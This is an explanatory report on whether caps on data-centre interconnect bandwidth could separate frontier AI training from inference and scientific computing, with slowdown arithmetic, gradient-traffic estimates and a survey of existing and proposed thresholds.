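# Can an interconnect threshold separate frontier AI training from legitimate computing?

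## Why network speed might tell AI training from other computing

An interconnect limit caps how fast groups of AI chips can exchange data with one another. AI governance researchers have suggested such caps as part of an international agreement to limit or halt frontier training, meaning all the computing that produces a new model at or beyond the current largest scale. They hope a cap could be low enough to keep thousands of chips from training a model together, yet high enough for the same chips to continue their other work.

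The chips that train AI models also run finished models for users (inference), and scientists use them to forecast weather and simulate molecules. An agreement that shut all of this down would probably attract few signatories, so inspectors would need a way to tell permitted from forbidden computing while the machines are running.

Inspectors can learn little about a workload's purpose from the calculations inside a chip. Training a language model and answering a question with it both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and much scientific software does the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered sorting workloads by outside measures such as power consumption, but thought this would likely be difficult if a state wanted to cheat. Inspectors could learn more by re-running samples of the declared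 work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Traffic between chips is easier to check, and doing so doesn't require seeing any code, data or model weights.

### Chips, pods and the networks between them

Accelerators are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Manufacturers usually mount two to eight of them in one server, called a node, and nodes sit in racks, which are cabinets about two metres tall.

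Three networks serve these machines. The scale-up network links the accelerators in a node or, in newer designs, a whole rack. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) puts its speed at hundreds of gigabytes per second for each accelerator. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives about 600 GB/s for NVLink, Nvidia's version, on servers with the A100, a chip now several years old. The scale-out network, or backend network, is slower and connects nodes and racks, typically at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per accelerator. The frontend network carries prompts, responses and files in and out of the machines, often at about 200 Gb/s for a whole node.

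In those figures, a lower-case b stands for bits and a capital B for bytes, and a byte is eight bits. So 400 Gb/s is 50 GB/s, about a twelfth of the NVLink figure, and a 200 Gb/s frontend link shared by an eight-chip node gives each accelerator only about 3 GB/s. Writers on interconnect limits use both units, sometimes on the same page, and confusing them makes a figure wrong by a factor of eight.

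A pod is a group of accelerators with fast links among themselves and slower or capped links to everything outside. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), a passive copper cable carrying 224 Gb/s reaches only about a metre, which limits pods built on scale-up links alone to roughly one rack, or 72 to 144 GPUs. Optical links could allow pods of more than 1,152. A regulator need not use these limits as the pod boundary. The example pod in Scher and Thiergart's proposal has 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which fill sixteen of the usual eight-GPU servers. Its fast links therefore include part of the scale-out network, and the cap applies to the rest of that network.

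### How thousands of chips train one model

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called weights. In a forward pass the computer takes in text as word fragments, called tokens, and multiplies them through layer after layer of weights until it has a prediction of the next token. Inference is that operation over and over. Training adds two more steps. A backward pass calculates, for every weight, how the prediction error would change if that weight moved slightly; the result is the weight's gradient. The computer then shifts each weight a little way against its gradient,

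new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

and begins again with fresh text.

One chip does not have enough memory to train a large model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of fast memory in a server with eight H100s, and training has to store a lot of other data too.

Time is the bigger obstacle to training on a single pod. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod of 128 GPUs processed about 131,000 tokens at each step of Llama's training, while the whole cluster processed 16 million, so more than 120 such pods must have run in parallel. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) mentions a 54-day stretch of that run. A single pod would have needed about eighteen years to do the same work. Developers of the largest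 models therefore use tens of thousands of accelerators at once.

Each Llama pod held a replica, a complete working copy of the model. In this arrangement, called data parallelism, each replica reads different text and calculates its own gradients. The replicas then average their gradients in an exchange called gradient synchronization, so that each applies the same update and the copies stay identical. The average is what a single machine would have calculated from all the text. The exchange moves a number for every weight in the model, and in conventional training it happens at every step, which for Llama meant about every six seconds.

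Within a replica, engineers split up the model itself, and they can do so in three ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices of a single layer into pieces and puts them on different accelerators. These must combine partial results inside every layer, so even small delays hurt, and the traffic normally stays on the scale-up network.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different accelerators. Each one passes its intermediate results, called activations, forward to the next, and in training gradients come back the other way.
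- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Engineers spread the sub-networks over many accelerators, and each accelerator then sends data to all the others, in amounts that depend on where the tokens need to go.

Serving a large model uses these three splits too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the number of accelerators that cooperate in this way at dozens or low hundreds, for both training and inference. Training differs in how much data the replicas exchange with each other. When a company runs a hundred replicas for its users, each one takes in and produces text independently. These replicas have nothing to average, so they have almost no reason to exchange data. A hundred replicas in training must constantly synchronize their gradients, which are vastly larger than the text.

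### From the fixed set to a switch that inspectors can see

The proposal follows from that difference. It would keep the links inside a pod fast enough for one replica to run well, and throttle the links between pods so that many replicas cannot be trained together.

An early version of this idea appeared in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that tightened restrictions on selling AI chips to China and other countries. The bureau asked the public for designs that would keep chips out of large training clusters, so that it could exempt those chips from the restrictions. Its example was a product containing a set of up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would use a cryptographic signature to prove that it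 belonged to the set, and tamper-proof hardware on the chip would guard the key. Buyers could still train small and medium models.

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, developed the idea of a "fixed set", a small group of chips that the manufacturer binds tightly together and that cannot easily connect to others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit them with introducing the mechanism, although the bureau's question already contained its main parts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists what designers still have to work out, including how large the set should be, how much bandwidth it should have to the outside, and how to replace a broken chip without letting other outside chips join.

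A limit built into the chip does nothing about chips already in data centres, so Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the networking equipment instead. A physical switch would give each pod either ordinary speed, around 400 Gb/s, or about 1 Mb/s, and inspectors would confirm the setting with occasional visits and security cameras. The slow setting is enough for text but far too slow for loading a large model, so operators would get the fast setting periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. The cap also has to cover every route out of the pod. Scher and Thiergart worry about hidden radio transmitters, since a 500 Mb/s link, about the speed of a 5G phone, might be enough for training spread over many sites. They suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

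They rate the feasibility of this design as high and expect it to take less than two years, but concede that a government could undo it as easily as it installed it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for the world to build a "Compute Pause Button" for large training runs. They compare the two versions in much the same way, judging that limits on a building's cabling are quicker to deploy, while limits inside the chip take years longer but last better.

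Sarbakysh and Moskvin have since tested the idea on real machines, though only on two nodes with two GPUs each. As the theory predicts, they found far more traffic between the nodes during training than during inference. They describe their monitor, which was software on the operator's own machines, as "trivially spoofable", so the experiment provides very little evidence about enforcement.

### The claim, and three reasons to doubt it

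The claim to test is that some uplink cap, a limit on the bytes per second crossing a pod's boundary in each direction, would stop frontier training or slow it enormously while leaving inference and science more or less unharmed. Scher and Thiergart want a cap to make large training take so long, perhaps a hundred times longer, that nobody would find it worthwhile, though they do not expect it to make such training impossible.

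Training may not be unusual in needing tight coupling between chips. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and the chips that hold neighbouring blocks must swap values at every time step, so a simulation too large for one pod would run into the cap just as training does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test any such program. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* describes inference as limited by the size of the scale-up pod, with scale-out links too slow to compensate. This favours larger pods, which can also train larger models without sending anything across their boundaries.

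Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, modelled training and inference workloads on up to 4,096 GPUs. They found that network speed hardly affects each workload until it drops below a certain point, where performance collapses, and that this point is quite different for different workloads. The paper examined how much network capacity to buy for a supercomputer, not caps thousands of times below normal speed. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that all inference tolerates the same cap.

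On the other hand, a growing part of training may not need fast links between pods. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a program scores them so that the model can learn from the best. Making the attempts is inference, which pods can do separately, sending back little more than text. That text would fit under any cap that lets the pods serve users. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar possibility, that developers might one day spend most of their computing on having models write training data and little on updating weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point to LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights and so has far fewer gradients to exchange. They leave open whether a cap would stop any of this.

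Research is also reducing the bandwidth that training needs. Under a method called DiLoCo, replicas of a model train separately for hundreds of steps between synchronizations, and other techniques compress the data they exchange. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth by two orders of magnitude with comparable results. They conclude that the long-term value of fixed sets is "increasingly questionable" and would use them only alongside mechanisms that track total computing. Scher and Thiergart had already assumed a larger saving, a factor of 10,000, when they chose their example cap, and they think further progress is unlikely to bring training traffic down to the level of text. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a hundredfold cut in training traffic defeats a cap set just below what ordinary training needs but may not affect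 one set just above what inference needs. The disagreement is about how large the gap between those two levels is and how fast it is shrinking.

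## What a clean threshold would have to do

How wide the gap needs to be depends on how much harm an agreement can tolerate on each side of it. Scher and Thiergart put a number on the training side, a run that takes about 100 times longer. For inference they ask only that it stay efficient, which isn't precise enough to test. A testable definition needs a number for both. A bandwidth *b* separates cleanly if

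- frontier training under *b* takes at least 100 times as long as it would without the cap, whichever training method the developer chooses, and
- every legitimate workload under *b* takes at most a few percent longer, say 5 percent.

A workload's slowdown factor is the time it takes under the cap divided by the time it takes without one. The words "whichever" and "every" make the definition of a clean threshold demanding. A developer who wants to cheat will pick the training method that the cap slows least, and the agreement promised to leave alone even the permitted user whom the cap slows most. We therefore have to compare the training method that needs the least bandwidth with the permitted workload that needs the most, rather than compare averages.

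The figure of 100 is a judgement. Applied to the 54-day stretch of Llama's training, it gives almost fifteen years. Whether a bigger factor would be worth having depends on how many chips escape the cap altogether. If a fraction *h* of the world's chips is hidden, and the cap slows all the others by a factor *S*, the world's remaining capacity to train models is at most

*h* + (1 − *h*)/*S*

of what it was before. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in a proposal called Plan A that monitoring might keep the hidden share as low as 0.1 percent, which is the optimistic end of its range. With *S* at 100, the remaining capacity is then 1.1 percent, nearly all of it in the capped chips. With *S* at 1,000 it is 0.2 percent, and a still tighter cap gains little, because the hidden chips set the floor. If inspectors miss 1 percent of chips, they reach that point at about 100.

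### The slowdown formula

Take a workload that runs in steps. In each step a pod computes for *T* seconds and has to send *V* bytes across its boundary, under a cap of *b* bytes per second, so sending takes *V*/*b* seconds. If the pod stops computing while it sends, the step grows from *T* to *T* + *V*/*b*, and the slowdown factor is

*S* = 1 + *V*/(*bT*)

If the pod can start on the next step while it sends, the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

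*S* = the larger of 1 and *V*/(*bT*)

The workload's natural rate is *V*/*T*, the bandwidth at which sending takes as long as computing. The slowdown depends only on the ratio of that rate to the cap. The two formulas never differ by more than a factor of two, and at a slowdown of 100 they agree to within one percent, so for training it hardly matters which applies.

For permitted work, it matters a lot whether sending and computing overlap or alternate. A workload that overlaps them runs at full speed once the cap reaches its natural rate, but one that alternates needs a cap 20 times its natural rate to keep the slowdown to 5 percent. Together, the conditions on training and permitted work mean that a clean threshold can exist only if the lowest natural rate among training methods is far above the highest among permitted workloads. It must be at least 100 times as high if the permitted work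 overlaps, and about 2,000 times as high if it alternates.

Scher and Thiergart's example narrowly passes this test. A pod in the Llama run had to send about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s. They suppose that developers learn to exchange a hundredth as much data a hundredth as often, which cuts the rate to 13.1 MB/s. The same pod serving the same model takes in at most about 85 KB/s of text. Their suggested cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, would slow the low-communication version of the training run by a factor of 105 and let all the text through.

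The ratio of 13.1 MB/s to 85 KB/s is 154. A cap would therefore work only between 85 and 131 KB/s, and only because a server can read new requests while it answers old ones. If the server had to alternate between the two, the same cap would make serving 68 percent slower. A simulation may have to alternate if it can't continue until values arrive from neighbouring servers.

Averaging gradients is only one way to spread training over many pods, and a cheater could choose another. Scher and Thiergart also consider a very deep model with its layers split over 128 pods, where each token sends 5,000 two-byte numbers across each boundary between pods. At 125 KB/s, only 12.5 tokens get through per second, or 1,250 if the traffic is compressed a hundredfold. Llama's cluster processed 2.6 million tokens per second, about 2,000 times the compressed rate. The margin is comfortable, but it should narrow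 as models grow, because the data passed between layers grows more slowly than the model does. Scher and Thiergart call the calculation illustrative and say that a proper limit would also have to cover other ways of splitting the work.

### Which bandwidth?

A limit in gigabits per second means little unless it specifies what is being measured. The rated link speed of a single chip is the easiest to check, because the manufacturer fixes it and a customs officer can read it off a datasheet. But it doesn't show how many chips an owner has joined together, or how.

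A limit on a machine or a pod describes the actual wiring, but its effect depends heavily on which links the rule adds up. Suppose a rule allows 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s). If the limit applies to each of the sixteen servers in a Llama pod, the pod has 200 GB/s in total, enough for its 131 GB/s of gradients. If it applies to the pod as a whole, the same training run takes about eleven times longer.

A threshold also has to specify the period over which traffic is measured. Training traffic comes in bursts that can last only milliseconds, so its peak rate is far above its average. In their two-node experiment, Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled traffic every 15 seconds and averaged it over five minutes. They point out that a cheater could time the bursts to fall between samples, so they also set a cumulative limit of 2 GB in any hour. That averages about 560 KB/s, which is stricter than the 1 MB/s rate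 limit they suggest.

Cumulative totals also show a weakness in Scher and Thiergart's plan to let operators load a new model every 48 hours at full speed. Over 48 hours, a 125 KB/s cap allows 21.6 GB. Loading Llama once takes about 810 GB, so the exception allows about 37 times as much data as the cap. A pod could use the exception to receive or send a complete set of weights.

Separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic would close much of this gap. Loading a model brings data into a pod, whereas a pod taking part in training must also send its results out, so the fast setting could apply to incoming traffic alone. Scher and Thiergart want separate limits, although their example uses the same number for both directions. By their figures, a pod generating text with Llama sends out only about 17 KB/s, so the outgoing cap could be much tighter.

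Finally, a link also has latency, the delay before the first byte arrives, which adds a fixed wait to every exchange, however small. Replicas that average their gradients communicate only about twice per step. If each exchange waited 50 milliseconds, a plausible delay between distant data centres, Llama's 6.2-second steps would grow by less than 2 percent. A program that exchanges small messages a hundred times per second of computing would take six times as long. A limit based on latency would therefore greatly slow tightly coupled simulations while barely affecting ordinary data-parallel training, which is probably why the proposals use bandwidth.

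### Caps and alarms

Engineers can apply the same threshold as a cap or as an alarm. A cap physically limits how fast data can cross the link. An alarm leaves the link fast and alerts someone when traffic exceeds the threshold. It needs trustworthy measurements and an inspector who will act on them, but it can catch training that a cap would only delay.

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, an ordinary training run on a model with 8 billion weights moved more than 10 TB between two nodes at roughly 2 GB/s, which takes under an hour and a half. With DiLoCo and 500 steps between synchronizations, the total fell to about 100 GB. The alarm still went off because each synchronization produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, well above the 1 MB/s threshold.

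Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would also keep forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time. That is right for the ordinary run, which would need about 116 days to send 10 TB. But sending 100 GB would take only 28 hours, roughly twenty times the length of the original run and well short of a hundred times. A cheater could also send that data more slowly. At 500 KB/s it would take a little over two days and stay under both the rate limit and the hourly limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their evasion attempt as naive and did not try this. Their model was tiny by frontier standards, and a large one would have far more to send, so the experiment is better evidence about alarms than about how well a cap would hold at full scale.

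### Lines that people have already drawn

Governments and researchers have drawn up quite a few interconnect thresholds. The table gives them in bytes per second, with their status in early December 2026.

| Line | What it measures | Bytes per second | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export rule, October 2022 | Rated link speed of one chip, both directions added | 600 GB/s | Commerce dropped the criterion in October 2023 |
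| US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | One chip's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination | Whatever the H20 achieves | US signalled in July 2025 that it might allow sales |
| House amendment text, June 2026 | Interconnect bandwidth of one chip | 1,100 GB/s | Not law |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Network between machines in one data centre | 12.5 GB/s (100 Gb/s) | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
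| Commerce reporting proposal, September 2024 | Network between machines, wherever they stand | 37.5 GB/s (300 Gb/s) | Never became a final rule before the order's revocation |
| MIRI draft agreement | Sum of bandwidth between servers | 3.1 GB/s (25 Gb/s) | Proposal |
| Plan A | The backend network as a whole | None; operators remove it | Proposal |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Traffic between nodes | 1 MB/s | Prototype |
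| Scher and Thiergart | Uplink of a 128-GPU pod, each direction | 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) | Illustrative proposal |

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so a chip with slower links could escape the rule. Nvidia designed such chips for China. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Bureau of Industry and Security believed these chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the Bureau removed the interconnect criterion and judged chips by their computing performance, their performance per unit of area and whether the maker intended them for data centres.

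The US has since returned to using interconnect as a criterion for export controls. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or combination of the two. It said it was worried that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of July the government had signalled that it might allow H20 sales.

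Congress may set a fixed interconnect threshold. An amendment text from June 2026, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, covers any chip with an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more. It also calls for an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", which Senator Jim Banks (2026) lists as part of his AI OVERWATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. A chip needs to meet only one of the amendment's criteria to be covered. One that computes fast enough is covered however slow its links are, so chipmakers could not avoid the controls by slowing the links, as they could in 2022.

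Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to clusters rather than chips. It required owners to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were in one data centre, "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (Federal Register, 2023). "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of links joins them. Using MIRI's figure for the speed of an H100, a cluster would need about 100,000 of those chips to reach 10^20 operations per second.

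The order also used this definition in its instructions for rules that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on such a cluster. The same training spread over several sites would not have counted.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed permanent reporting rules with a different cluster definition (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal tripled the network speed threshold to 300 Gb/s and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre. The department estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the proposed thresholds for models and clusters. It had not finalized the rules, which were meant to carry out the executive order, when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

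The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has drafted an agreement for governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. It would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gb/s, or if they work together over a network. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 Gb/s because it is slower than the links in AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would never break the rule by accident. In April 2026 MIRI concluded that the definition left a loophole for training spread over many small, unregistered sites. It kept the bandwidth threshold and added a limit on each cluster's memory.

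Plan A would have operators physically remove the backend network instead of setting a numerical threshold. They would leave the frontend, which typically gives each accelerator about 3 GB/s. A rack of 72 accelerators would still have about 225 GB/s of bandwidth to the outside, more than the 131 GB/s that a Llama pod needed for its gradients. Removing the backend would therefore do little to limit training unless inspectors also capped frontend bandwidth.

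The thresholds range from 125 KB/s to 1,100 GB/s, a factor of almost nine million, mostly because they serve different purposes. The export rules describe a component, whose fast links may only connect chips inside a server. The executive order, the Commerce proposal and the MIRI draft use network speed to identify clusters that deserve attention. They can set the threshold near the normal speed of a data-centre network, since clusters below it are unaffected. A cap like Scher and Thiergart's also has to hamper training below the threshold, so it has to be just above what permitted work needs.

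None of the cluster thresholds would work as a cap. If each were the limit on the uplink of a 128-GPU pod, conventional training of Llama would take about 4.5 times longer at the Commerce figure, 11 times longer at the executive order's and 43 times longer at MIRI's. The low-communication version that Scher and Thiergart assume would slow by less than one percent at any of them.

### How a line fails, and why it ages

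A threshold fails if training passes under it or if it catches work that the agreement meant to allow, and moving it to fix one failure can cause the other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that a node with two GPUs sent out up to about 700 KB/s while generating images. Under a cap of 125 KB/s, those bursts would take more than five times as long. A cap of 1 MB/s would allow them at full speed, but it would slow Scher and Thiergart's low-communication training by a factor of only 13. A pod of 128 GPUs would presumably produce far more image traffic than two GPUs, making the conflict worse. Scher and Thiergart anticipated this problem and suggest that many pods handle only text, while pods that handle images or video get additional oversight.

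A threshold that works today will become outdated. Faster chips finish each step sooner, which raises the natural communication rate of both training and serving, so a fixed cap becomes stricter for everyone. Larger models have more gradients to exchange, which raises the rate for training alone, while better training methods lower it. The cap would have to rise as hardware improves and fall as training methods improve. If those methods improve fast enough, no cap could restrict frontier training without also restricting legitimate computing. The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model may also fall until the whole run fits inside one pod, where no uplink cap applies.

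For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a node of 72 current GPUs might need about 1.4 MB/s to serve text. That is eleven times the cap Scher and Thiergart proposed less than two years earlier. Conventional training of such a model would send about 134 GB/s from each node, nearly the same as for Llama. If low-communication methods reduced this by the same factor of 10,000, training would need 13.4 MB/s, less than ten times the rate for serving. No cap could then slow training a hundredfold without also slowing serving.

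These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the serving figure is somewhat high. It also assumes two bytes per token, but Scher and Thiergart think text could compress to less than one bit per token. At one bit, the ratio would rise back to about 150. So whether a clean threshold exists for text could depend on how well operators compress it.

Such numbers have needed frequent revision. The 2022 chip criterion lasted a year, and Commerce proposed tripling the executive order's network-speed threshold after eleven months. Under the House amendment text, Commerce could not adjust the technical criteria until two years after delivering its AI strategy to Congress. Scher and Thiergart expect that limits will have to be reset continually, which is one reason they would rather have switches that inspectors can adjust than limits that manufacturers build into chips.

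## How much communication synchronizing gradients takes

Data-parallel replicas exchange a number for every weight at every step, so each replica's traffic depends only on the size of the model, the number of bytes per gradient value and the length of a step. Anyone can estimate it on paper without knowing how much text the replica has just read or how many other replicas there are.

### One number per weight, in each direction

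The arithmetic is simplest if a central machine, which engineers call a parameter server, does the averaging. Each replica sends its whole list of gradients to the server, which sends back the average. For a model with *W* weights and *p* bytes per gradient, a replica sends

*V* = *W* × *p*

bytes at every step and receives *V* bytes too.

Large clusters usually avoid the server, because a single machine would struggle to receive lists from hundreds of replicas at once. A common substitute is the ring all-reduce, in which the replicas form a circle, cut their lists into pieces and pass the pieces to their neighbours. Each piece goes round the circle once to collect every replica's contribution, then again so that every replica receives the total. Each replica sends and receives almost 2*V*. The estimates below use the smaller figure, *V*, which is more favourable to a developer working under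 a cap.

Spreading a replica over many accelerators doesn't reduce the total communication between replicas. Each accelerator holds a slice of the weights and averages gradients for only that slice, with the accelerators that hold the same slice in other replicas. But the slices add up to the whole model, and the gradients for all of them have to cross the pod boundary.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3, the Chinese company DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient, *V* is 1.34 TB. Two bytes is a low estimate, because DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in one-byte numbers but kept the gradients in a longer format so that training stayed stable. If a step takes 10 seconds, a pod holding one replica has to send 134 GB/s and receive as much. The table shows what happens when the pod's connection is slower than that.

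| Uplink cap per pod, each direction | Time to send the gradients once | Slowdown factor | Length of a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 15.5 days | about 134,000 | 22,000 years |
| 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s) | 3 hours | about 1,070 | 176 years |
| 3.1 GB/s (25 Gb/s) | 7 minutes | about 43 | 7 years |
| 12.5 GB/s (100 Gb/s) | 107 seconds | about 11 | 21 months |

The factors assume that a pod can compute the next step while it sends the gradients from the previous one. If it has to stop and wait, each factor goes up by one, which is noticeable only in the bottom row.

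No developer would accept the top two rows, because a single pod can do the whole run by itself, working through every replica's share of the text in turn without exchanging gradients. If the run would normally use *n* pods, one pod takes *n* times as long, so no uplink cap can slow the developer down by more than a factor of *n*. For the Llama run, with a little over 120 pods, the limit is a factor of about 120, or the eighteen years that a single pod would have needed. Linking the pods stops being worthwhile once an exchange takes longer than one pod would need to do every replica's work for that step, which for Llama happens at a cap of about 1 GB/s. A cap of 1 GB/s therefore slows conventional training as much as a cap of 1 MB/s would, and tighter caps only affect developers who have found ways to communicate less.

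### The same calculation for Llama

Scher and Thiergart got their 131 GB/s for Llama 3.1 405B in the same way, and their assumptions mostly favour the developer. They assume that a parameter server averages the gradients and that each gradient takes two bytes. In choosing two bytes, they set aside problems in Llama's own training that they expect developers to solve. They calculated the pod size, 128 GPUs, by dividing the run's total number of GPUs by its number of data-parallel replicas.

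At the 1 Mb/s cap that Scher and Thiergart propose, a pod would need 75 days to send Llama's gradients once. That would slow conventional training about a millionfold if the developer kept the pods linked. They set the cap that low to slow down low-communication training, and they call their estimate of its traffic "a large source of error". They also assume that the developer keeps the central copy of the model on a server without a tight cap, perhaps outside any monitored data centre.

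The calculation also uses an older chip, the H100. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with about 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 GPUs and rates each at 2.4 times the performance of an H100. If a pod of 128 GB200s ran Llama's training 2.4 times as fast, a step would take 2.6 seconds instead of 6.2, and the pod would need about 314 GB/s to synchronize gradients at that pace.

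Mixture-of-experts models require much more communication per unit of computing. Each token passes through only about 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights, but a batch contains enough tokens to use all the experts, so the replicas have to average a gradient for every weight. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) estimates that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. For the same amount of text, V3 needs about a tenth of the arithmetic but exchanges two-thirds more gradients. If a pod of H100s processed 131,000 tokens per step for V3, as it did for Llama, a step would last about 0.6 seconds and the pod would need roughly 2 TB/s. A developer would avoid this by giving each pod far more text per step, as the 10-second step in the table assumes.

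### Why a bigger batch doesn't remove the cost

A developer can reduce the slowdown factor on a slow link by processing more text per step, because the pod computes for longer while the gradients stay the same size. If a batch ten times as large also let the developer take a tenth as many steps, the cap would lose most of its effect.

A bigger batch reduces the number of steps a training run needs, but only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the direction that would improve the model on all text, and averaging over four times as much text halves the random error in that estimate. While the error is large, a bigger batch allows longer, more reliable steps. Once the error is small, extra text barely changes the estimate. The steps can't get much longer either, because a gradient describes the slope at the current weights, and the slope changes as the weights move.

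The batch size at which these returns start to run out is the critical batch size. Researchers at OpenAI proposed a simple approximation in 2018:

steps needed = *N* × (1 + *C*/*B*)

Here *B* is the batch size, *C* is the critical batch size and *N* is the number of steps the run would need even with an unlimited batch. In ordinary data-parallel training, pods exchange gradients at every step, so each pod has to send its gradients at least *N* times.

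Suppose a developer normally trains the 671-billion-weight model with a batch of exactly the critical size, and inspectors then cap each pod at 100 Gb/s. An exchange now takes 107 seconds, so the pods can read almost eleven times as much text while they wait. The larger batch cuts the number of steps by 45 percent, and even an infinitely large one could only halve it. The run therefore takes about 6 times as long as it would without the cap, rather than the 11 times it would take if the batch stayed the same size. It also reads about 6 times as much text, and so uses about 6 times as much computing.

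A developer whose usual batch is much smaller than the critical size can cut more steps by enlarging the batch. If the usual batch were a tenth of the critical size, the number of steps could fall by as much as a factor of eleven, and the slowdown at 25 Gb/s would be about 5 instead of 43. Frontier developers probably can't cut as many steps, because a batch that keeps hundreds of pods busy is already large. But they rarely publish the critical batch size of their models, and it tends to grow during training, so the figures in the table are best read as upper estimates. The minimum of *N* exchanges doesn't apply to DiLoCo and similar methods, because their replicas don't synchronize at every step.

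### What the traffic inside a replica adds

Gradient traffic is a small part of what a training cluster's network carries. A pod of 128 accelerators with ordinary 50 GB/s links can send 6.4 TB/s, and in the example above, synchronizing its gradients takes 134 GB/s, about 2 percent of that. Most of the remaining traffic comes from splitting a single replica over many accelerators.

In tensor parallelism, the accelerators that share a layer usually add up their partial results twice per layer for every token. V3 represents a token between layers as a list of about 7,000 numbers. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, that would come to 1.7 MB per token in the forward pass alone.

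Pipeline parallelism needs far less communication, because the list crosses each boundary between groups of layers only once in the forward pass, as 14 KB. It might need less bandwidth than gradient synchronization. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a very deep model split over many pods, the forward traffic across each boundary would be 26 GB/s at Llama's pace. A pod in the middle of the chain also passes gradients back to the pod before it, so it would send about 52 GB/s in total, about 40% of the 131 GB/s that data parallelism needs.

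The pipeline's traffic grows with every token the model reads, though, so a larger batch doesn't help a cheater. The pods also can't save up their exchanges for later, because each pod needs the previous pod's output before it can start.

Expert parallelism put the heaviest load on DeepSeek's network. In each layer, V3 sends a token to experts on up to four nodes at one byte per number, and the results come back at two bytes per number. That is up to 84 KB per token in each layer and about 5 MB per token over the whole model, and the backward pass roughly doubles it. Training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so each GPU processed about 1,500 tokens per second. The expert traffic must then have averaged something like 16 GB/s per GPU, about fifteen times the gradient traffic per GPU in the 128-accelerator example.

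This estimate fits the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, in which sending tokens between nodes took about as long as the computing itself, so the engineers overlapped the two. They spread the experts over 64 GPUs and the layers over 16 stages. If those splits multiply in the usual way, one copy of the model occupied 1,024 GPUs and the whole cluster held two copies.

A cap on a 128-accelerator pod would rule out that arrangement. DeepSeek would have had to fit each replica into one pod so that only gradients crossed the pod's boundary.

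### How much developers pay for bandwidth

Meta gave each GPU in its 2026 cluster 100 GB/s of backend bandwidth, twice the 50 GB/s in Nvidia's standard GB200 design. Ardestani and colleagues explain that this took two network cards per GPU, and that a CPU has too few connections to serve two GPUs with two cards each. So Meta paired every GPU with its own CPU, put 36 GPUs in a rack instead of 72, and cabled pairs of racks together. The backend network uses 8 to 9 percent of the site's 150 megawatts of power.

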